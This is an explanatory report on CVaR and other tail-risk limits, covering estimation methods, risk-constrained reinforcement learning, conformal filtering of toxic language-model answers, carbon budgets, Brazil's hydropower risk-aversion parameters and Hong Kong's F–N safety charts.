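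### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Extreme-value methods estimate rare losses from the pattern of more common ones. If k of N observations exceed a high threshold u and the tail follows a power law with index a above 1, CVaR beyond that threshold is approximately

u × (k / (N(1 − β)))^(1/a) × a / (a − 1).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 losses exceed 2 and the estimated tail index is 3. The estimated CVaR at 99.9% is then 2 × 50^(1/3) × 1.5, or about 11.1. This estimate uses all 50 losses instead of only the largest. *Extreme Conditional Tail Moment Estimation under Dependence* reports simulations in which an estimate of this kind was often more accurate than existing alternatives. Cai, Einmahl and colleagues (2013) use extreme-value methods to estimate a bank's average loss in market crashes so rare that the sample may contain only about one.

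The CVaR estimate depends heavily on the tail index, which has a standard error of about 3 / √50, or 0.42, in this example. An index of 3.5 gives a CVaR of 8.6, while an index of 2.5 gives 15.9. The central estimate satisfies a limit of 12, but a planner who allows for an index of 2.5 has to exclude the policy.

Extrapolation also assumes that large losses arise in much the same way as smaller ones. It does not work for D, because D has no smaller losses to extrapolate from.

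### Limits that hold for nearby distributions

A planner can also require the CVaR limit to hold for every distribution close to the estimate. Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda (2013), in *Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization*, use this kind of robust optimisation because the usual estimate depends on so few scenarios. The number of policies the rule excludes depends on how the planner defines "close".

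One version allows the true probability of any scenario to be up to twice its estimate. At 95%, this has the same effect as an ordinary CVaR limit at 97.5%. Another version allows any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, for which the highest possible CVaR is the mean plus √(β / (1 − β)) standard deviations. At 95%, the multiple is 4.36, compared with 2.06 for normally distributed losses. A policy with a mean loss of zero is therefore allowed at most 47% of the standard deviation that a normal model would permit.

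A third version uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. For example, a distance of 0.5 allows 0.5% of the probability to move to losses that are 100 higher. If losses have no upper bound, allowing a distance of d adds d / (1 − β) to CVaR. The table applies each version to the four original policies at 95%.

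| Distributions allowed | A | B | C | D | Admissible at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate only | 1 | 10 | 32 | 40 | A, B, C |
| Probabilities up to twice the estimate | 1 | 10 | 40 | 80 | A, B |
| Same mean and standard deviation | 1 | 14.1 | 35.8 | 125 | A, B |
| Wasserstein distance of at most 0.5 | 11 | 20 | 42 | 50 | A, B |

All three versions exclude C, which has a benefit of 8, and leave B, with a benefit of 6, as the best choice. If the estimate was right, the planner loses 2 units of benefit.

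Of the three, only the Wasserstein version explicitly adds a fixed allowance for losses missing from the record, but it adds this allowance to every policy, whether or not the policy could have such losses. At 99%, a distance of 0.5 adds 50 to CVaR, so a limit of 35 excludes all four policies, including A, which always loses 1. The planner can use a smaller distance as more data arrive, or rule out losses that are physically or contractually impossible.

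## How is a tail limit imposed on policies that machines learn?

In reinforcement learning, a program finds a policy by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusting the policy towards those that work best. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, such as a robot's position and speed, and the policy picks an action. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Each step brings a reward and sometimes a cost. One run from start to finish is an episode.

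The policy's benefit is its expected total reward. Its loss L is the total cost of an episode, which varies between episodes. The constrained problem is, as usual, to maximise the benefit while keeping the CVaR of L at level β at or below ω. Most work on safe reinforcement learning caps the expected value of L instead.

### Why a cap on expected cost is not enough

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes is four times the budget.

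They also looked for this pattern in trained policies. In one task, a simulated robot has to reach a series of goals without touching hazards, with a budget of 25 units of cost per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. The table gives the averages for five standard methods that cap expected cost.

| Method | Return (total reward) | Mean cost | CVaR at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
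| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO kept its mean cost within the budget, but the mean cost of its worst tenth of episodes was still 139. The other four methods also exceeded the mean limit, so their results are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of the weakness of mean limits. On two harder tasks, the CVaR was 9.8 to 18.2 times the budget.

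A mean limit can control the tail if it is strict enough. Because costs are never negative, the mean of the worst tenth is at most ten times the overall mean, so a mean limit of 2.5 guarantees a 90% CVaR of no more than 25. But it would also exclude a policy whose cost is exactly 20 in every episode, even though that policy's CVaR is only 20. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that mean-cost constraints can improve tails indirectly but do not specify how the upper tail behaves.

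### Learning under a CVaR limit

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, put the CVaR limit into the training itself. They start from the minimisation formula for CVaR and attach a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on breaching the limit. With rewards in place of the costs that they minimise, the training program looks for a policy and a threshold ζ that maximise

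benefit − λ × ( ζ + E[max(L − ζ, 0)] / (1 − β) − ω ),

while it adjusts λ in the opposite direction. This is a Lagrangian method, and each round has four steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes under the current policy.
2. Raise ζ if more than a share 1 − β of the episodes cost more than ζ, and lower it if fewer do. This moves ζ towards the VaR.
3. Change the policy so that actions from high-reward episodes become more likely and actions from episodes that cost more than ζ become less likely. The penalty on such an episode is λ times its overshoot, divided by 1 − β.
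4. Raise λ if the estimated CVaR is above ω, and lower it, though never below zero, if the estimate is below ω.

Suppose β is 95%, ω is 15 and ζ is currently 10. Out of 1,000 episodes, 80 have costs above 10, and they exceed it by 5 on average. Since 8% of episodes exceed ζ and β allows only 5%, ζ rises. The estimated conditional value at risk is 10 + 0.08 × 5 / 0.05 = 18. This is above ω, so λ rises too, and high-cost episodes count more heavily in the next round.

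The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that the threshold ζ adjusts fastest and λ slowest. The threshold can then settle near the VaR of the current policy before the policy changes much, and the policy can adjust to each value of λ. Chow and colleagues prove that the process converges to a locally optimal policy, which no small change within the limit can improve, though a very different policy may be much better.

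The limit is a hard constraint on the final policy, but training enforces it through a penalty, so policies can breach it during training. A penalty can also fail to select some policies, as described earlier. If the only policies were A to D and the limit were 35 at 95%, the multiplier would rise while the program selected D and fall while it selected B. The multiplier would hover around 0.13, and the program would never select C. The convergence proof avoids such cases by assuming that the policy's action probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters.

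### The early results

In the first experiment, a buyer has up to 20 periods to buy goods. The price doubles or halves at random in each period, and waiting costs a little. The limit on CVaR at 95% was 3. Chow and colleagues compared methods that learn from whole episodes ("policy gradient") with methods that also learn to predict future costs from each state ("actor-critic"). They simulated each finished policy 10,000 times.

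| Method | Mean cost | VaR at 95% | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no limit | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

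The CVaR limit raised the mean cost by 70% with the first kind of method and by 21% with the second. In the last row, the chance constraint lowered VaR but raised CVaR from 3.331 to 4.006, a pattern also seen in portfolio choice.

Both CVaR-limited policies had a CVaR well below the limit of 3, so they gave up more than the limit required. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optimality and suggest combining the cautious policy with the unrestricted one to use the slack. If the combination's CVaR were the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs, the unrestricted policy-gradient policy could have a share of about 41%. But if the combination is a random draw between the two policies, its CVaR is at least that average and may be higher, so the safe share is at most about 41%.

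In the second experiment, a program chose advertisements for simulated visitors to a website. The limit required an average of at least 0.12 clicks, discounted over time, among the worst 5% of visitors. With policy gradient, that average rose from 0.037 to 0.126, while the overall mean fell from 0.396 to 0.287. These early tests used small tasks, but later methods still use the same structure of a policy, a threshold and a multiplier.

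### Why the policy has to know the running cost

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best action depends only on the current state, but with a CVaR limit it also depends on the cost already accumulated in the episode. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a shortcut adds a cost of 8. A robot that has incurred no cost can take the shortcut and finish below the threshold, with no tail penalty. If a robot in the same position has already incurred a cost of 9, the shortcut raises its total to 17, and the 7 above the threshold is penalized. A policy based only on the robot's position can't distinguish the two cases.

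Chow and colleagues add a number to the state that starts at ζ and falls by the cost of each step, with an adjustment for discounting. If it is negative at the end of the episode, it gives the overshoot. Time, the original state and this number are enough to choose the best action, so the policy does not need the rest of the history. However, the problem becomes larger, because the program has to learn what to do for every combination of the original state and the added number.

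### When training finds no admissible policy

The method also assumes that some policy has a CVaR strictly below ω. If none does, the estimated CVaR is above the limit in every round, and λ keeps rising. The program then in effect minimises tail cost regardless of reward, but its policy still exceeds the limit. The published algorithm doubles the ceiling on λ whenever λ reaches it, so the search would never end.

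Tetteh and Fleming ran into this problem in practice when they tried four kinds of stricter or tail-aware constraint on the robot navigation task. As each constraint penalised cost more heavily, return fell towards zero, but the 90% CVaR stayed above about 130, well above the budget of 25. None of the 17 policies in their main comparison met the limit. Training may have missed an admissible policy, so this does not prove that the admissible set was empty.

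On the two tasks with the worst initial tails among those in which simulated robots run under a speed limit, several methods met the tail limit without losing most of their return, including ordinary Lagrangian methods with a lowered cost budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differed from those in navigation because of how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Such episodes were common in running. In navigation, safe episodes either achieved little or were too rare to control the worst tenth of episodes.

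### A plan that breaches its limit after bad news

A drone operator has a limit of 50 on CVaR at 95%. The drone has a 10% chance of meeting a storm. If it flies on through the storm, it has a 20% chance of crashing, at a cost of 100. In clear weather nothing goes wrong.

The plan "fly on whatever the weather" loses 100 with probability 2%, so its CVaR is 0.02 × 100 / 0.05 = 40, and it is admissible. When the storm arrives, the chance of a crash is 20%, so the whole 5% tail consists of crashes and the CVaR of flying on is 100. If the operator applies the same limit again, the drone has to turn back, even though the plan already allowed for the storm.

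This time inconsistency can also work the other way, when a plan breaches the limit at the start but meets it after every piece of news. In the earlier lottery example, policies B and F each had a 95% CVaR of 10, but a coin toss between them had a CVaR of 12.5. Under a limit of 11, the plan to toss the coin is inadmissible before the toss but admissible after it, whichever side comes up.

A policy trained under a static limit carries out the original plan whether or not there is a storm. The inconsistency becomes a practical problem when someone rechecks the limit during the episode or retrains the policy halfway through. Banks face a similar choice about whether to recheck a trader's limit every day.

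### Static and nested measures

A nested measure removes the inconsistency by applying CVaR at every step, working backward from the last. For the drone, the first calculation gives a risk of 100 after a storm and 0 in clear weather. The second treats these as losses with probabilities of 10% and 90%. Storms fill the whole 5% tail, so the nested CVaR is 100. Under a limit of 50, the plan is inadmissible from the start, and the operator will look for one that turns back in storms.

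Nested measures are also easier to compute, because the program can work backwards one step at a time, as it would with expected cost, without tracking the running cost. This doesn't work for static CVaR, because minimising it for a whole episode is different from minimising CVaR at each step, as *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out.

But a nested measure compounds caution over the steps. In the dual form of static CVaR at 95%, an adversary may multiply the probability of any episode by at most 20. With a nested measure, the adversary may multiply the probability of each step's outcome by up to 20. Suppose a loss of 100 occurs only if three independent events happen in a row, each with a probability of 5%. The loss has a probability of one in 8,000 and a static CVaR of 0.25, but its nested CVaR is 100, the same as if it were certain. Over hundreds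 of steps, a nested limit can come close to a worst-case rule. The nested value is also hard to explain to a board or a regulator, since it is not the mean loss in any stated share of episodes.

The choice between a static and a nested measure depends on who is accountable for the losses and when. A static measure suits a limit on a fleet's results over a year. If someone has to justify each flight as conditions change, a nested measure fits better, although the operator may need a lower β at each step to keep the limit from forbidding almost everything.

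### Carrying the tail share forward

A static plan can be rechecked consistently if the confidence level changes with new information. At the start of the drone's flight, the tail is the worst 5% of cases. All losses follow storms, so the adversary raises the probability of a storm from 10% to 100%, a factor of ten. The tail share after a storm must grow by the same factor, to 50%. Since 20% of stormy flights lose 100, the mean loss in the worst half of them is 0.2 × 100 / 0.5 = 40, which equals the CVaR at the start.

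In a separate 2015 paper, Yinlam Chow and other co-authors built an algorithm on this idea. It adds the current tail share, instead of the running cost, to the state. The tail share is easier to handle because it lies between 0 and 1, and a single calculation seemed to give the best policy for every starting tolerance. In 2023, however, Hau and colleagues found a small counterexample in which the algorithm returns a policy that is not the best.

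*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains the failure. The policy's action in each state depends on the current tail share, which the adversary's choices determine. To put more weight on a bad state, the adversary has to increase the tail share there, which can switch the policy to a different action. The algorithm therefore never checks some of the worst cases for the actions the policy will take, so it can underestimate the policy's risk but never overestimate it.

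Their second result is that a single deterministic policy based only on the state and the current tail share may not be optimal for all tolerances. In the same small problem, the best of three actions depends on the tail share at the start. One action is best for shares below 37.5%, another from there up to 68.75%, and the third above that. But starting shares of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to a tail share of 50% at the decision, so such a policy takes the same action in all three cases and is wrong in at least two.

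Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each tolerance. A planner who wants to tighten β may therefore have to train a new policy rather than adjust a setting on an existing one, even if the task has not changed.

### Replacing the tail with the mean and variance

Only episodes above the threshold ζ affect the tail penalty, so a stricter confidence level leaves fewer episodes to learn from. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* tries to recover some of the lost information by adding quantile gradients to the update, so that training can use every episode.

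Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, leave the tail out of the calculation. Their target is a chance constraint on losses of ω or more. They enforce it through the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality, and later renamed the paper *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. If μ is the mean cost and σ its standard deviation, the chance constraint holds whenever

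μ + σ × √(β / (1 − β)) ≤ ω.

Every episode contributes to the estimates of μ and σ, however high β is. Fewer episodes fall in the tail as β rises, and the later version of the paper gives this as a reason for the approach.

The left-hand side is also the highest CVaR that any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can have, and one of the robust limits described earlier uses this value. A policy that passes the Cantelli test therefore also satisfies a CVaR limit of ω, and any policy that satisfies that CVaR limit also satisfies the VaR limit.

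This caution can exclude a policy whose losses always stay within the limit. Policy B can never lose more than 10, but the left-hand side comes to 14.1 at 95%, so a limit of 12 excludes it. The test also penalises variation in either direction, so a policy can fail because some of its episodes have unusually low losses. And although the variance uses every episode, neither it nor the tail reflects a disaster that has not yet occurred in any episode.

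#### How the method trains

The variance depends on the square of the total cost, which is not a sum of separate costs for each step. Tangri and Calliess solve this by adding the running cost, y, to the state. A step with cost c then adds c² + 2yc to the squared total. For costs of 3 and then 4, this gives 9 + (16 + 24) = 49, which is 7².

Training uses a squared version of the Cantelli condition, σ² × β / (1 − β) ≤ (ω − μ)². This condition is misleading when the mean cost μ is above the limit ω. With ω = 20, raising μ from 30 to 40 increases the right-hand side from 100 to 400, so a worse policy would seem closer to compliance. When μ reaches ω, the program therefore switches to a cap on expected cost until the mean is back below the limit.

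Each update is allowed to change the policy only slightly, and a theorem bounds how far one update can breach the Cantelli condition. The bound can be very loose because one of its factors is √(2δ) × γ / (1 − γ)², where δ limits the size of the update and γ is the discount factor applied to future costs. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this factor is about 1,400.

#### Ice, snow and batteries

In the first test, a simulated agent has to cross a small grid. A tile of deep snow always costs 2. A tile of ice costs 0.5, with a 10% chance of a slip that costs another 10, so its mean cost is only 1.5. Under the limit, the total cost must stay below 15 with 95% probability.

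Crossing six tiles of ice would cost 9 on average, while six tiles of snow would cost exactly 12. But the icy route has about an 11% chance of two or more slips, which bring its total cost to at least 23. In the experiment, an unrestricted method and one that capped expected cost both took the icy route. A method with a CVaR limit met the constraint on average but still had some violations. Only the new method switched entirely to snow.

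In the second test, a four-legged robot has to run as fast as possible with at most a 10% chance of emptying its battery. With a battery of 500 units, the robot could start training within the limit, and under the new method it never exceeded the battery threshold. Methods that measure breaches directly had to fail sometimes to learn. With a battery of 50 units, the robot started training in breach of the limit, and only the new method controlled battery use while still performing competitively.

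Learning without a single failure would be valuable for a real robot, but the evidence so far comes from simulators, with five runs per method. In both tests, ordinary variation in cost gives some warning of the danger. A policy like D would give none, because it loses nothing until it loses 400.

### Filtering a language model's answers

A developer can also apply a tail limit without retraining a language model, by rejecting its worst answers using a cutoff chosen on data held out from training. Quantile risk control, which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, bounds CVaR and other tail measures for this purpose. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) developed a less conservative version.

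Their loss is a human rating of how toxic an answer is, from 0 to 1. Human ratings are expensive, so an automatic scorer has to do the filtering in everyday use, even though it may disagree with people. The calibration works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of prompts, generate several answers to each, and collect human ratings and automatic scores for all of them.
2. For each possible cutoff, keep only the answers that score below it. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among those answers, or zero if none are left.
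3. Estimate the CVaR of these losses across prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cutoff for which this upper bound, and the bound for every lower cutoff, is within ω.

Raising the cutoff can only add answers and never lowers the loss, so the search needs to set only one number. In use, the system generates answers until one scores below the cutoff. With a 95% margin and a large enough sample, the chance that the true CVaR exceeds ω is at most about 5%, even if the automatic scorer is poor. A poor scorer requires a lower cutoff, so the system has to generate more answers before one passes.

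The earlier bounds hold for samples of any size, but they cover all tail measures at once and so are wider than necessary for CVaR. One of them shifts every quantile upwards by √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) for n prompts. With the 6,000 prompts used here for calibration, the shift is about 1.75 percentage points, so the top 1.75% of the distribution must be assigned the largest possible loss. This is about a sixth of the tail at β = 90% but the whole tail at 99%, where the bound therefore cannot certify any limit below the maximum loss.

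#### What a stricter limit costs

If a share p of the answers to a prompt pass by scoring below the cutoff, the system needs 1/p attempts on average. That is two attempts if half the answers pass and 20 if one in 20 does. A few difficult prompts can account for most of the attempts. If half the answers pass for 99 prompts but only one in 1,000 passes for the hundredth, the average is about 12 attempts per prompt.

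Chen and colleagues tested limits from 0.15 to 0.35 on answers from LLaMA 2 7B, a small model released in 2023. The average number of attempts rose as the limit fell. Fewer attempts were needed on average when the automatic scorer agreed more closely with the ratings used in place of human judgement.

They also calculated how low the CVaR would be if someone could remove exactly the most toxic answers:

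| Share of worst answers removed | CVaR of the rest |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.81 |
| 5% | about 0.58 |
| 10% | about 0.36 |
| 15% | about 0.22 |
| 20% | about 0.14 |

Even a perfect filter would therefore have to discard about a tenth of the answers to meet a limit of 0.36, and about a fifth to meet one of 0.14. A real filter also discards harmless answers that its scorer wrongly rates as toxic. A system can meet any limit by refusing to answer, since a refusal counts as a loss of zero, but the measure does not account for how unhelpful refusals are.

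In this experiment, an existing toxicity classifier rated the answers in place of people, and versions of it retrained on skewed data served as the automatic scorers. The results show that the calibration works when the ratings reliably measure harm, which real ratings may not do.

#### Prompts that change

The guarantee applies to future prompts only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Suppose answers to hostile prompts have a toxicity of 0.8 and all other answers have a toxicity of zero. If 1% of the calibration prompts are hostile, the 90% CVaR is 0.01 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 0.08, and the system meets a limit of 0.1. If the share of hostile prompts rises to 10% after release, the CVaR rises to 0.8, even with the same model and filter.

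*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) builds a CVaR guarantee of this kind into training, so the model can adapt to the limit instead of relying on a filter added afterwards. The guarantee has a similar restriction because it requires the losses to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the order of past and future cases would not change their probabilities.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, which the same four researchers made in their 2025 filter. Their new program adjusts the cutoff after every answer. It keeps a running estimate ζ of the VaR and calculates ζ + max(L − ζ, 0) / (1 − β), where L is the latest loss. If the result is above ω, the program lowers the cutoff in proportion to the difference, and if it is below, the program raises the cutoff.

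With β = 85%, ω = 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and ζ at 0.05, a harmless answer raises the cutoff by 0.0025. An answer with a toxicity of 0.7 lowers it by about 0.21, and it takes about 86 harmless answers to reverse that drop.

After T rounds, the CVaR of all the losses so far provably exceeds the limit ω by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the prompts. In tests with Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, the CVaR stayed close to 0.1 as the sampled answers became more toxic over time. A fixed cutoff, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, rejected too many answers and so kept the CVaR far below the limit.

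The worst-case guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. With the settings above, it limits CVaR to about 0.26 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.115 after a million. It covers the whole record rather than the next answer, so a single disaster can still occur before the cutoff is adjusted.

The method also requires someone to measure the true loss after each round, which for toxicity means rating the answers that users receive. The proof also relies on a fallback that is certain to be safe. A language model can decline to answer, but a drone in a storm may have no safe fallback.

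## How are tolerances set and changed in public policy and AI development?

The training methods described so far take the confidence level β and the risk limit ω as given. In public policy somebody has to choose them, and few of the rules are CVaR limits. Climate targets and land-use rules near dangerous plants cap probabilities, while Brazil's electricity planners penalize the worst costs. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, without estimating how much harm it might cause.

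### Carbon budgets

Global warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide (CO2) people have emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a cap on further CO2 emissions, called the remaining carbon budget. Because nobody knows exactly how much warming each tonne causes, climate scientists publish a separate budget for each probability of staying within the limit. Keeping emissions within the 67% budget for 1.5°C would give a 67% probability of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A government that adopts this budget is applying a chance constraint with β = 67%.

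The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, published carbon budgets in 2021 that run from the start of 2020. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) updated them to run from the start of 2026. The table also gives the year in which emissions would have to reach zero if they fell in a straight line from their 2025 level of 42 billion tonnes a year. Emissions would then average 21 billion tonnes a year until they reached zero.

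| Probability of staying within 1.5°C | Budget from 2020 (billion tonnes) | Zero emissions by | Budget from 2026 (billion tonnes) | Zero emissions by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2043 | 130 | 2032 |
| 67% | 400 | 2039 | 80 | 2029 |
| 83% | 300 | 2034 | 30 | 2027 |
| 90% | – | – | 10 | 2026 |

A path that started in 2020 and reached zero emissions at the start of 2040 would have emitted 420 billion tonnes, which was admissible at 50% but not at 67% or 83%. In 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) could find only one path within the budget, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares*. Emissions on that path fall steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031, which fits the 50% budget in the table but not the 67% budget.

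No policy is admissible at 83% any longer. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, more than the whole 83% budget at the start of the year. The 67% budget will have about 37 billion tonnes left at the end of December, or ten months of emissions at the current rate.

The 50% budget shrank by about 370 billion tonnes between the two estimates. Forster and colleagues attribute about 250 billion of this to emissions from 2020 to 2025. About another 100 billion comes from a revised estimate of aerosols, the airborne particles that cool the planet and will become scarcer as countries burn less fossil fuel. The new estimate excluded paths just as a stricter tolerance would have, although the tolerance stayed at 50%.

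These probabilities cover only the uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to CO2. When Forster and colleagues include other uncertainties, such as warming still to come from past emissions, the budgets for low temperature limits become negative at high probabilities. Success or failure in cutting other greenhouse gases can also change any budget by around 200 billion tonnes, more than the whole 50% budget. The difference between the June figure of 130 billion tonnes and the 150 billion that the Global Carbon Project published in November is small by comparison.

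Once a limit excludes every realistic path, a planner has to loosen it or give it up. In October 2026 UNEP stopped measuring countries against paths with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, and adopted a scenario with a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. These are chance constraints on peak warming and on warming at the end of the century. For a 67% chance of staying within the limit, the carbon budget is 390 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 550 billion for 1.8°C, about five to seven times the budget for 1.5°C.

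Governments' latest pledges fall short of even the looser limit. It requires total greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, whereas the pledges would cut them by 11–15% if fully implemented, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Returning to 1.5°C would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air, and UNEP is unsure whether removal on that scale is possible.

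A chance constraint limits the probability that warming exceeds a target, but not how far warming exceeds it. Emitting a further 500 billion tonnes of CO2 would give an even chance of staying within 1.7°C, but also slightly more than a one in ten chance of exceeding 1.9°C. A CVaR limit at 67% would instead cap the mean warming in the hottest third of outcomes. For 500 billion tonnes, that mean is roughly 1.9°C if the uncertainty is close to normal.

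Carbon budgets have no legal force of their own, but a court can give them some. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on a national budget of 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020, which the government's environmental advisers had derived from a 67% chance of staying within 1.75°C. The existing climate law would have let Germany use up most of that budget by 2030, and the court ruled that this left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to later years. Parliament then raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut to 65%. If the advisers had used a lower probability or a higher temperature, the budget would have been larger, and the old target would have left more of it for later.

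### Brazil's reservoirs

Brazil gets much of its electricity from dams. Water that turns a turbine today is not available in next year's drought, but saving it means burning more fuel now. The official planning models, NEWAVE and DECOMP, choose how much water to hold back by minimising

(1 − λ) × mean cost + λ × CVaR of cost.

The CVaR covers the worst α of the rainfall scenarios, so α = 15% corresponds to β = 85%. Brazilian officials write α = 15% and λ = 40% as (15,40). The CVaR acts as a penalty, not a limit, because a lower mean cost can offset a higher CVaR. If every cost doubled, the same policy would still be optimal, even though its CVaR would be twice as high.

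CT PMO/PLD (2026), the technical committee that maintains the models, lists every change to the pair. The last two columns below show the factors by which the formula multiplies a scenario's probability when the scenario is inside the worst share and when it is outside.

| In force from | Pair (α, λ) | Scenarios in the worst share | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | (50,25) | 1.25 | 0.75 |
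| May 2017 | (50,40) | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| January 2020 | (50,35) | 1.35 | 0.65 |
| January 2023 | (25,35) | 2.05 | 0.65 |
| January 2025 | (15,40) | 3.27 | 0.60 |

Before 2013 the models minimised mean cost alone. In years of persistent drought this could drain the reservoirs so far that the authorities had to run expensive thermal plants outside the normal order of cost, as CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2026) describes. Since 2013 the weighting has shifted towards fewer and worse scenarios, apart from a small step back in 2020. NEWAVE applies the weighting at each stage, working backwards through time, so risk aversion accumulates across stages as it does with nested risk measures.

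The 2025 change was meant to keep the tolerance roughly where it was, although it looks like a sharp tightening. Brazil had switched to a version of NEWAVE that represents reservoirs in more detail, and the old pair of (25,35) allowed too much risk in the new version, according to Miguel (2025). The energy ministry treats (15,40) in the new version as equivalent to (25,35) in the old version, which planners of new power plants still use. The technical committee also found that different values of α gave similar results if λ changed to match. The pair therefore does not measure caution in a way that is comparable across models.

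#### What a higher weight costs

For 2027, the committee tested five values of λ with α at 15%. In one scenario, rivers carry 80% of their usual energy and the reservoirs start as low as in January 2021. The table compares each setting with the older model at (25,35). Thermal generation is averaged over time, and the marginal cost is for the south-east and centre-west, in reais per megawatt-hour.

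| λ | Stored energy at the end (percentage points) | Thermal generation (megawatts) | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −3.6 | −1,012 | −107.9 |
| 35% | −2.5 | −633 | −59.6 |
| 40% | −1.0 | −164 | −46.3 |
| 45% | +1.3 | +437 | +24.4 |
| 50% | +3.2 | +1,175 | +163.9 |

Raising λ from 30% to 40% adds 2.6 points of stored energy and about 62 reais to the marginal cost, or 24 reais per point. Raising it from 40% to 50% adds 4.2 points and 210 reais, or 50 reais per point. Extra security gets more expensive as the planner requires more of it, just as the shadow price of a hard limit in a convex problem rises when the limit is tightened.

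A lower λ does not save all of this money. The government's monitoring committee for the electricity sector, the CMSE, compares reservoir storage with a reference curve and can order extra thermal generation if storage falls below it. In the drier scenarios with low reservoirs, less cautious settings led to more of these orders. Consumers pay for the fuel through a separate charge instead of through the market price.

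The models also contain minimum reservoir levels, which for 2027 range from 20% of capacity in the south-east to 30% in the south. In NEWAVE these are soft constraints. Reservoirs can fall below them, but the largest breach incurs a penalty set at the cost of the most expensive thermal plant.

#### The decision for 2027

The technical committee scored each setting by the thermal generation it produced, as a percentage of what the reference curve called for. The least cautious setting to reach 100% was (15,35), and (15,40) reached about 106%. In a public consultation, 29 of 45 respondents preferred (15,30), 11 preferred (15,40), 4 preferred (15,35) and 1 preferred (15,25). Supporters of a lower weight argued that (15,40) kept electricity needlessly expensive and harmed Brazilian industry. Supporters of (15,40) cited recent dry years, possible trouble with fuel supplies and investors' need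 for stable rules.

The CMSE kept (15,40) on 10 June 2026. According to the energy ministry's *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco* (MME, 2026), it did so because this pair comes closest to the existing level of risk aversion and because charges for emergency generation have fallen greatly in recent years. The CMSE had asked in December 2025, before the consultation, for that level to stay the same. If it had aimed for 100% on the reference curve instead, the same study would have pointed to (15,35).

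The decision came a month late because the CMSE wanted to include new plants that had won contracts in March. In a very dry scenario with well-filled reservoirs, adding these plants lowered thermal generation by 1,700 megawatts, stored energy by 7.4 points and the market price by 102 reais, even though the pair had not changed. The model saved less water because more backup was available.

Some objections concern the model rather than the weight. According to Canal Solar (2026), the electricity trader Comerc argued that NEWAVE's calculations do not converge properly and that the extreme scenarios do little to distinguish one setting from another. If the calculations have not converged, part of the difference in results between two settings may be numerical error.

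### Dangerous plants and the people near them

Safety regulators often limit accidents with an F–N chart, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a line that falls as N rises, and a plant's accident frequency has to stay below the line at every N. The line therefore sets a series of chance constraints, with a smaller permitted probability for each larger death toll.

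Hong Kong's planning guidelines apply such a chart to sites like chlorine stores, gas works and oil depots:

| Deaths | Unacceptable if more frequent than | Acceptable if less frequent than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million years | 1 in 100 million years |

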